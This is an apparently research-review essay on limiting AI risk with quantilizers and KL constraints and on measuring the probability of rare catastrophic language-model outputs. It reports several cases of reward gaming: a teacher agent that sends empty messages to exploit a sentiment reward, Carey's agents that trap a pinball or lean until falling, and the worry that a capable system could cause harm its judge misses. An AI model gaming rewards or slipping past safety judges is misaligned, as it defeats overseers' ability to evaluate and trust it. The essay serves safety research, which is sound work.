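In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a language model for moving away from its pretrained version, as measured by KL divergence. But the same divergence can permit very different risks. Suppose the base distribution gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with a divergence of 4.6 nats from that distribution causes the catastrophe at most once in 10,000 decisions. An agent restricted only by a 4.6-nat limit on divergence can cause it 38% of the time, because it can use the entire limit to make that one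 event more likely.

Both figures assume that the base distribution is trustworthy. If that distribution is a trained imitator, an agent can match it exactly and still be infinitely far from the person being imitated. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an action that the imitator sometimes takes but the person never does.

They also show that total variation would be a worse constraint than KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. If total variation is limited to 1%, an agent can move 1% of its probability onto the highest-scoring action, even if people never take that action. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base distribution.

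### The first time something new happens

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method starts with every computer program that could predict the data, gives each n-bit program a weight of 2^−n, and then shifts weight toward the programs that predict well.

Suppose the imitator's data consist of years of records from hospital engineers, none of whom ever faced an outage longer than 24 hours. One program predicts that the engineers will keep behaving as they have. Another makes the same predictions until the first outage longer than 24 hours, then predicts whatever actions maximize some score. Both programs fit every record equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. The second program is longer because it must also specify the event, the score, a target for the score and a method of searching for strategies.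 If that takes Δ extra bits, the second program has 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

The proof builds a switching version of this kind for every program the imitator considers. When the new event occurs, the switching versions therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Let π be the behavior they predict, which comes as close to the maximum score as the target requires. For every sequence of actions a,

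$$M(a)\ge 2^{-\Delta}\pi(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|M)\le\Delta\ln 2.$$

(The published theorem has a slightly looser constant.) An agent with a larger KL allowance than this can follow π, even if the people in the data would never behave that way. It can also imitate people until something new happens, which uses none of the allowance, and then use all of it.

More data helps only a little. It makes the events that have never happened harder to describe, which increases Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

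The result is less alarming once we put numbers on Δ. The paper describes the fixed part as a small amount of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. Even if everything fitted into 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 bits. The theorem would then guarantee only that the dangerous behavior has a probability of at least about 10⁻²⁴¹, and a single decision by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to at most 10⁻²³⁹.

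The same 800 bits come to about 555 nats, which is a lot for one decision but not for an agent's lifetime. A limit of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 555 nats after 555,000 tokens. An agent that quantilizes separately at each decision with q = 0.01 reaches that total after about 120 decisions. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to long-running agents than to a quantilizer that makes one choice. It also gives only a minimum probability for the behavior, and a real imitator could assign it far more.

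### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that plays a teacher in a written conversation. The pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies. Another model rated how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token conversation. Mixtral was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

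A fixed penalty per token worked badly because the agent ignored it once it had found a good enough strategy. The researchers therefore built the limit into the agent's network and gave each agent a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then also replied with nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

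Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent hardly had to diverge from it. Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the limit on total divergence left the share of empty turns about the same at 10 nats and increased it at 20. The longer conversations had a lower average divergence per token but were no more humanlike.

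GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each side:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The experiment shows that a limited divergence can permit a large and unwelcome change in behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the agent was exploiting excess mass. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral is probably more than 10 nats from people. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted such conversations. Web text also includes blank forms and broken transcripts, so a perfect imitator of it would sometimes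 produce silent teachers too.

Cohen and colleagues, who published the paper at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, acknowledge the gap between its theory and its experiment. Solomonoff induction is not a practical algorithm, and both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning were too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence was a simple strategy, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the best strategies tend to be simple. The agents also weren't quantilizers, and even the smaller allowance corresponds to a q about 220 times smaller than 0.01.

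### Which catastrophes are simple?

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It claims that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to stumble into at random. A system that sometimes causes harm deliberately should therefore do so far more often than a benign one does by accident, and even a rough estimate of the risk might be enough to tell them apart.

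The claim is plausible for the document's example, an engineering assistant that designs a doomsday device. Suppose the design needs 50 correct decisions and a blundering model gets each one right 10% of the time. The chance of a working design is 10⁻⁵⁰, and selection with q = 0.01 raises it to at most 10⁻⁴⁸. If the imitator's excess mass consisted only of blunders like this, it would pose little danger even after quantilization.

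But a capable imitator wouldn't make the 50 decisions independently. If it started writing as an expert weapons designer, it might get each decision right 99% of the time and complete the design in 61% of attempts. The improbable part would be starting that way. The same was true of the silent teacher, where the agent's early switch accounted for almost all of the improbability.

The two arguments also use different ideas of complexity. A doomsday device is complex because few sequences of actions produce one. In the theorem, a behavior is simple if a short program can generate it, however long and complicated the resulting plan. "Search for the plan with the highest score" is a short instruction, but carrying it out may take an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computation, so the instruction is enough, whereas a neural network has to be able to find the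 plan. The complexity argument is therefore strongest for weak imitators and becomes weaker as imitators get better at planning.

Some catastrophes are simple in both senses. A database command that is missing its final condition can delete every record, and a patient monitor can kill someone by failing to sound an alarm. The Alignment Research Center defines catastrophes more narrowly, as things that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life. It would class a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. But a hospital would want C to include the deletion of its records. Simplicity also depends on the tools available, since an imitator with access to a control system may be able to do with one command what would otherwise take a long and careful plan.

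In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) offer a further argument that imitators are safe when nobody selects among their outputs. They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction and reject all of them. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. One could reply that no human has ever had the opportunity, so we have little evidence about what people would do with it.

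One argument Cohen and Hutter reject, which they attribute to Krueger, is that an imitator might learn "do this optimally" instead of "do this as a human would" because the first is often a simpler idea. They answer that the imitator has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

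The proof of the theorem uses models like that, and Cohen and Hutter co-wrote both papers. The two positions are compatible, however. The cumbersome models have so little weight that an imitator that only samples will almost never follow them, but reinforcement learning can find the behavior they predict and make it common. A quantilizer falls between these cases because it can increase the probability of that behavior, but by at most a factor of 1/q per decision.

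### Selecting people's actions before training

A designer can also select before training the imitator, as Carey did by training networks only on the best-scoring human demonstrations. The selection then acts on things people did, so it can't favor errors the network hasn't made yet.

Let e be the excess mass on C of an imitator trained on all the demonstrations, and e′ that of an imitator trained on the top fraction q. The two procedures have these limits:

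$$\text{select afterwards: }\ \frac{P(C)+e}{q}\qquad\qquad\text{select first: }\ \frac{P(C)}{q}+e'.$$

Selecting first avoids dividing the excess by q, but it leaves less training data. With q = 0.01, the imitator learns from 1% of the demonstrations. If excess mass is inversely proportional to the amount of data, e′ is 100 times e and the advantage disappears. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, e′ is only 10 times e, and selecting first is better. Starting from a pretrained model might reduce e′ further, since it has already learned from much more text.

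Carey's tasks paired a true goal with a flawed reward. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach the finish quickly, but it was rewarded at each step for being far to the right. The reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but it was rewarded for leaning forward at the ankle, so the learner leaned until it fell. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, and the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The true score penalized that trick.

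The demonstrations for Mountain Car came from manual play, those for Hopper from Carey and a student volunteer, and those for Video Pinball from an existing dataset. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had only two layers of 20 units.

As q fell, the flawed reward rose in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. Carey had expected the strictest quantilizer to do well in Hopper, because the demonstrations with the most forward lean also did better on the true goal. The amount of data may have helped too, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. These experiments show that selection can avoid some crude exploits, but they provide little evidence about the rare errors of a language model, because none of them sampled many outputs from an imitator and picked the best.

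### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues address the problem in the imitator itself. Their "pessimistic" imitator deliberately underestimates probabilities and asks for help with the remaining probability. In the outage example, suppose the correct model assigns zero probability to engineers deleting the hospital's records. As long as that model is in the set the imitator uses, the imitator also assigns deletion zero probability, however many switching programs predict it. Neither a quantilizer nor a reinforcement learner with a finite KL allowance can then choose deletion.

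The guarantee depends on the correct model staying in the set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank the models by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If α is smaller than δ times the correct model's initial weight, the correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Their restaurant example used 531,441 models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the chance of ever losing the correct one is at most about five in a billion.

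An agent that optimizes relative to this imitator must be able to refuse to act, because the models may disagree so much that every action has probability zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished sequences a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever it can. They summarize the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do", whereas the usual KL penalty amounts to "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They expect the agent to perform somewhat above human level, but below the best a superhuman planner could achieve.

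The drawback is that the imitator may have to request help very often. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the pessimistic imitator, constructs a bad case with N equally likely models of a person and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model labels the right action as catastrophic. Since the decisions all look alike, the imitator has to request help on every one, so the number of requests grows in proportion to N. For realistic models of a person, N could be astronomically large.

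Cohen replied that the bound in the paper is even worse, but that the example is unrealistic. Most wrong models of a person would soon make a mistake about something ordinary and drop out, so at first the number of requests should grow only with the logarithm of N. The difficult models predict perfectly until one chosen moment, and the outcome then depends on their weight relative to the correct model's.

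Another comment sketches an algorithm based on this for choices between two actions, assuming a person who always does the same thing in the same situation. The algorithm discards every model with an initial weight below δ and assumes that harmful models have a total weight of at most ε. The imitator acts if the models that predict one action outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise, it asks the person. The number of requests is then roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at one in 1,000 and δ at one in a million, that is about 1,000 requests, which a company could easily handle. But another commenter thinks ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the discussion knows how to measure it.

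Asking for help can be dangerous in itself. A system in an emergency may have no safe way to wait, and many systems that rely on similar models might all stop at once.

A pessimistic imitator for language is hard to build, mainly because it has to compare the weights of a vast range of models, while ordinary training produces one network. Cohen and colleagues write that no state-of-the-art language model was trained this way, and they hope for a major industry effort to produce one.

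Researchers have tried simpler versions of the idea on small tasks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when several trained imitators disagreed, or when its own action was too far from the demonstrator's. The imitator proved more robust. But all the experiments they review used environments that restart after a failure, and a company that lets an imitator handle its clients can't restart those relationships.

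## Can the probability of a rare catastrophic action be measured?

For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to keep its risk at one in a million, the imitator's own probability of a catastrophic action, M(C), must be at most one in 100 million. A designer can't confirm this from the training loss, but can draw actions from the imitator and check them. An event with a probability of one in 100 million takes about 100 million draws on average to appear. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that M(C) is below that level takes about 300 million draws without a catastrophe. Estimating a probability of that size with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 10 billion draws.

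Computers can write 300 million plans, but each one must then be judged. At a minute per plan, a reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year would need 2,500 years. An automatic judge is faster, but if it flags one in 10,000 harmless plans, it raises about 30,000 false alarms.

The designer could rank the 300 million plans by score and judge only the top 1%. If none of those 3 million plans is catastrophic, the designer can be 95% confident that the quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is below about one in a million. This means judging 100 times fewer plans, but the result holds only for that score. The quantilizer's theorem bounds the risk for every score, but the designer needs M(C) itself to compute that bound.

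### Random inputs and random outputs

Researchers have developed several shortcuts, but they don't all estimate the same probability. Some let the prompt vary and others let the output vary. For a single decision, the quantilizer's bound depends on the output. If x is the prompt that describes the situation, then

$$Q(C\mid x)\le \frac{M(C\mid x)}{q},$$

where M(C | x) is the chance that a plain sample from the imitator is catastrophic in that situation. Averaging both sides over all the situations the system meets gives the same bound for its average decision.

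The average risk across prompts can be low even when the risk on a particular prompt is high. Suppose one prompt in a million leads the imitator to a catastrophic action 1% of the time, and all other prompts are safe. The average M(C) is one in 100 million, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average risk of at most one in a million. But on the dangerous prompt, the bound is 100%.

Tests that vary only the prompt usually have the model output its most likely token at every step. In the earlier database example, the model ends a deletion command too soon one time in ten under plain sampling, but it would never do so if it always output its most likely token.

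### Small models that output their top token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always output their most likely token, so only the inputs were random. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random strings of English words or pieces of Python code, each with independently sampled tokens.

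To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution through each model. They chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of the tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution R that favors the target token, then correct for having done so. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under R as under the original distribution D, it counts as a thousandth of an input:

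$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\left[\frac{D(x)}{R(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

The first method estimates how much each input token raises the target's score and makes the tokens that raise it most more likely, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

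The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its scores. One splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them in which the target token has the highest score. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

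Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination. The bell curve barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random makes the hash's probability easy to estimate.

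Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before ranking the methods they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a designer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that allows zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, most of all for these tokens.

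For a quantilizer, estimating the probability of a catastrophic action as zero when it is not is much worse than overestimating it. The first error would lead a designer to trust a dangerous imitator, while the second might only lead the designer to reject a safe one.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of activations reach a first level, 10% of those reach a second, and so on, eight levels give an estimate of one in 100 million. The method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and the fitted distribution's inaccurate tail caused some severe underestimates. The new method beat recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third when the error measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally,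 but recombination did better when the measure penalized underestimates much more.

This benchmark includes probabilities of one in 100 million and lower, but its reference values are noisy in that range. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%. The benchmark's main limitation is that it only covers events in which the model ranks a particular token first. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, whereas the behaviors people worry about involve producing long outputs or carrying out a plan.

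### Sampling from a less safe copy

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method much closer to what a quantilizer needs. It holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often plain sampling gives a harmful response, treating the whole response as the event.

Researchers tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures.

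Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time by sampling from a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They make the copy by steering, which means shifting the model's activations while it writes. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Both probabilities can be computed, so the estimate is right on average.

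Suppose the original model's probability of a catastrophe is one in 100 million, the copy's is one half, and every catastrophic answer has the same weight. In this best case, 100 samples from the copy give a standard error of 10% of the true probability, a precision that would take 10 billion samples from the original. In practice the weights vary, and they vary more for longer answers. If each token's contribution to the log of the weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total follows a bell curve, the same precision takes about 440 samples for 100-token answers and 4.4 million for 1,000-token answers.

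Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by generating only the first part of an answer with the copy and the rest with the original. They also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. They choose the settings by testing combinations on a tenth of the requests.

They report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The first claim is well supported for the more common failures. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the reference estimates come from 10,000 direct samples. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average in that many samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. If it appears once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about three in a million to six in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests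 with a reference estimate of zero, so it can't show whether the method works for them.

Some of the estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for the probability that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one request. That estimate may be right, but 10,000 direct samples are too few to test it.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the copy seldom produces. Suppose the original gives harmful answers one time in 10,000, and 90% of them are of a kind that the copy produces only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, that kind never appears, and the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate. In the other 0.5%, the estimate is about 180 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but a designer who does one run will probably underestimate the risk. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes this as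 a general limitation, since building a distribution that covers every failure usually requires the information the method is supposed to provide.

Mixing in the original at each token keeps the weights finite, but with a mixture that is 90% original, a weight can still reach about 38,000 over 100 tokens. Drawing half of the complete answers from the original instead would cap the weights at 2. But if the designer assumes nothing about which answers are catastrophic, showing that M(C) is below one in 100 million would take 600 million samples without a catastrophe, twice as many as direct sampling. Using the copy saves samples only if it fails in the same ways as the original.

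The weights also depend on accurate probabilities. Two programs running the same network can produce different probabilities, so a designer would have to compute the weights with the same software that the quantilizer uses.

### Forecasting from the highest observed risks

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording.

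In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test set to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest score among a larger number of prompts.

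On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With some invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | Two in a billion |
| 1,000 | 14 | Eight in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% |

A designer who tested 1,000 prompts would find none where the probability of a catastrophic action was above one in a million. If there were a million prompts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have a bound of about 80% on that probability for the worst prompt.

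Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, explains the straight line. For many distributions, the far tail takes one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel. They tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which they could calculate directly from the model's probabilities without sampling.

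A quantilizer's designer could do the same for any catastrophic action they can write down in full. This would give a lower limit on M(C), since C also contains every other wording of that action and every catastrophe the designer hasn't thought of.

The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. They were too low 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

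*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also includes a more realistic test, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 or 500 times. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half. Another test asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, using 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model). When no test prompt had led the model to prefer the bad option, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

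The method extrapolates to more prompts, but it doesn't help measure a very small probability for any one prompt. A designer who samples each prompt 500 times will get mostly estimates of zero if the true probabilities are near one in 100 million. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to get the inputs to the forecast with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have since tried it. They estimated the risk for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict the chance that the highest risk among the remaining requests would exceed various levels. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the requests used to make them and the requests used to test them were rewordings of the same 309 requests.

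Jones and colleagues' experiments cover deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. At that ratio, a forecast for 100 million decisions would require measuring probabilities for 100,000 prompts.

### When the test set misses a kind of failure

The straight-line forecast works only if the test prompts include the kinds of failure that dominate in use. Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into several parts. One part comes from fitting a line to a few top scores, and in nearly all practical settings it makes the forecast too high on average. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' results, in which underestimates were in the minority. Another part depends on how the tail curves and can make the forecast too high or too low.

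Estimating risk from a test set is dangerous when a rare kind of prompt has a high failure rate and the test set contains none. Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a small navigation game. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set contained 0.15 of them on average, while a deployment contained about three. The test set would miss the trap layouts 86% of the time, and the deployment would include at least one 95% of the time. When the test set misses them, a line fitted to its results gives no information about failures on trap layouts.

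They also gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and told the model never to reveal it. In one illustrative run with rare adversarial prompts, the worst prompt's forecast chance of extracting the password was 35%, but its actual chance was 93%.

The researchers propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. Rewarding predictability alone often made the models worse on many tasks, so they blocked any update that would raise a task's risk. The squared forecast error in the password game then fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst prompts became less likely to extract the password. But the researchers designed the failures in both experiments, and training on known kinds of failure can't reveal a kind that nobody has included.

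### Moving toward the tail in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial models. RareTrap uses the geometry of a second model's vocabulary to turn random points in a 200-dimensional space into 40-token prompts. This gives every prompt a definite probability, but the prompts are not samples of what users write.

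RareTrap then applies the same chain of levels as Parulekar and Liu's method. It runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses, and takes small random steps from them to find 900 more prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. It repeats this until enough responses reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The first three levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each reached by a tenth of the group before it, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about 0.034%, using 3,700 prompts. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used the whole token allowance and the user received no text.

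With groups of this size, reaching one in 100 million would take seven intermediate levels and about 7,300 prompts. But each level needs a measure of how close a response is to failure. Length works as a measure because a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than a response of 800 is. Many catastrophes have no such measure. A database command either includes its final condition or doesn't, and a safe command may give no sign that a slightly different prompt would produce a harmful one.

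In four comparisons, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no accuracy claims for much rarer events and warn that their figures aren't estimates of how often failures happen in use. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary geometry and 0.93% when they came from Qwen3-0.6B's.

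The open models in these tests always took their top token, so RareTrap measured randomness over prompts for them. A quantilizer would need a similar procedure that moves through outputs instead. Angell and colleagues describe work by Dorman and colleagues that does this with random walks over complete texts, but their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

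### How close are these methods to one in 100 million?

| Method | What is random | Event | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | One top-ranked token | One in a billion, in tiny models |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | A harmful response | About one in 10,000, with weak checks at that level |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts and outputs | A chosen text, keyword or behavior | Up to 1,000 times more prompts than in the test set |
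| Eshra and colleagues | Constructed prompts | A very long or repetitive response | About two in 10,000 |

For whole responses under plain sampling, the best-tested method has therefore been shown to work only for probabilities about 10,000 times larger than the target. It might well work for smaller ones. The gap matters less if the Alignment Research Center is right that catastrophes are too complex to happen by accident.

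All of the methods still need a judge that can recognize a catastrophe. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, even a perfect estimator will give a completely safe model a catastrophe probability of about one in 10,000. People can recheck the flagged responses, but they won't see the catastrophes the judge misses. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of catastrophe, the estimate leaves it out, however common it is. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

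The test prompts also have to resemble those the system will receive after release. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release, but they note that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. Suppose M(C) averages one in a billion on the test prompts, but one in 10,000 on a new use that makes up one in 1,000 prompts after release. The average after release is then about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the test result and ten times the limit the quantilizer needed.
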